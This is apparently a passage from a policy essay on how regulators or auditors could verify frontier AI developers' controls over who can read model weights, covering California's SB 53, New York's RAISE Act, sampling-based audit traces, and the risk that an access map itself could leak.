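California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. An engineer who used a copying job to take the weights would be an internal party. But the law doesn't mention service accounts, require a list of the software that can read weights, or set how often developers must review access.

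To protect their cybersecurity, developers can redact details from what they publish. They must describe the nature of the redactions, give reasons for them and keep the full information for five years. An investigator might therefore obtain details that the public never sees, but the law doesn't guarantee that they include an access list.

New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, also doesn't mention software accounts. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access to their models, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's. A developer could satisfy either law by describing its security in general terms, without giving a count of any kind.

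### What a verifier could ask for

A verifier might be a regulator, or an auditor whom the developer hires. The EU Code provides for independent security reviews only where a developer's own expertise is inadequate, so such a review isn't automatic even for signatories. Whoever does the work could ask for these records, all describing the same date:

- **Direct readers:** every person and machine identity with permission to read a copy of the weights, matched to the registry of places that store them.
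- **Control paths:** for each machine identity, the people who can make it read the weights without anyone else's approval, and the kinds of control the developer searched for.
- **Shared approvals:** the people who would need a colleague's approval, with a separate figure for those who need only a model's.
- **Exceptions:** emergency settings, exempt jobs and exposed credentials that the developer hasn't yet revoked.

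The verifier can check the first list against the storage logs. If an account read a checkpoint last month and isn't on the list, the developer should be able to show when it removed the account's permission. This check would also find accounts that a cloud provider created. It would miss an account that has permission but hasn't used it, so the verifier also needs the permission settings.

#### Tracing a sample by hand

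Control paths are harder to check because the developer's software finds only the kinds it looks for. The verifier could pick some reads from the storage log and have the developer trace each one:

1. Identify the machine identity and the job that made the read.
2. Find the exact code and settings that the job used.
3. Name the people who wrote and approved the latest changes to them.
4. Name everyone who could have changed the job, started another one under the same identity or issued a token for it that day.
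5. Compare those names with the developer's list of control paths.

A trace that fails at the second step is informative too, because it means the developer couldn't explain a similar read after a theft.

A modest sample can find widespread gaps. If five percent of traces would show that a person is missing, a random sample of 60 traces has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one percent would, the verifier needs about 300 traces for the same chance. A random sample of reads will mostly contain busy evaluation jobs, so the verifier should also choose some machine identities that rarely read anything. The worked example has only five machine identities, so the verifier could trace them all.

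The verifier can also start from employees. Suppose the developer in the worked example has 1,000 employees and reports that 21 can reach the weights alone, but forgets the 54 others who can do so only through the evaluation runner. The verifier picks 50 of the 979 unreported employees at random and checks each one's permissions on every platform. It has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 54. This test would probably miss a single forgotten administrator, so the verifier should examine the most powerful accounts individually.

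The developer has to finalise its lists before the verifier chooses the sample. Otherwise it could correct only the entries it knew the verifier would examine. The developer could give the verifier a digital fingerprint of the complete lists in advance, which would let the verifier detect any later change without revealing what the lists contain.

### The cost and the risk of such a map

Searching the graph takes little effort compared with collecting the permissions and agreeing on what counts as control. Manual traces add more work. If each takes four hours, 60 traces would occupy one person for six working weeks. Doing this twice a year, to match the EU's six-month interval, would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

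A regulator would face a larger burden. Repeating those traces at ten developers would take 120 working weeks a year, or nearly three full-time staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people and many other duties, so it would probably have to rely on outside auditors or examine fewer cases.

The greater danger is that the map could leak. A complete map would show a thief which employees to target and which forgotten service account leads to the weights, and it would contain personal information about staff. An intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may be able to reconstruct much of the map, but an outsider can't, and shouldn't be able to download it from an auditor's laptop.

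A verifier can reduce this risk by leaving the map with the developer. The auditor could work on the developer's premises, see code numbers instead of employees' names, and ask for real identities only in the sampled cases. The auditor would leave with a report containing the date, the definition of control, the totals and the number of traces that failed. Hu and Khurshid's question-based method would be less intrusive, but it gives only a minimum count.

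The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover information that developers send to the AI Office under the Code. Those rules restrict what officials may disclose, but they can't prevent a break-in, and a regulator holding complete maps from every developer would be a more attractive target than any single company. The AI Office would do better to inspect the maps where developers keep them and store only the results.

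Auditors could still disclose information by mistake or for a bribe, and even a short report might reveal that a developer has a serious weakness. The developer could fix that weakness before the auditor sends the report to anyone else. If nobody mapped the control paths, they would still exist, and the developer's security team would be unable to find them before a thief does.
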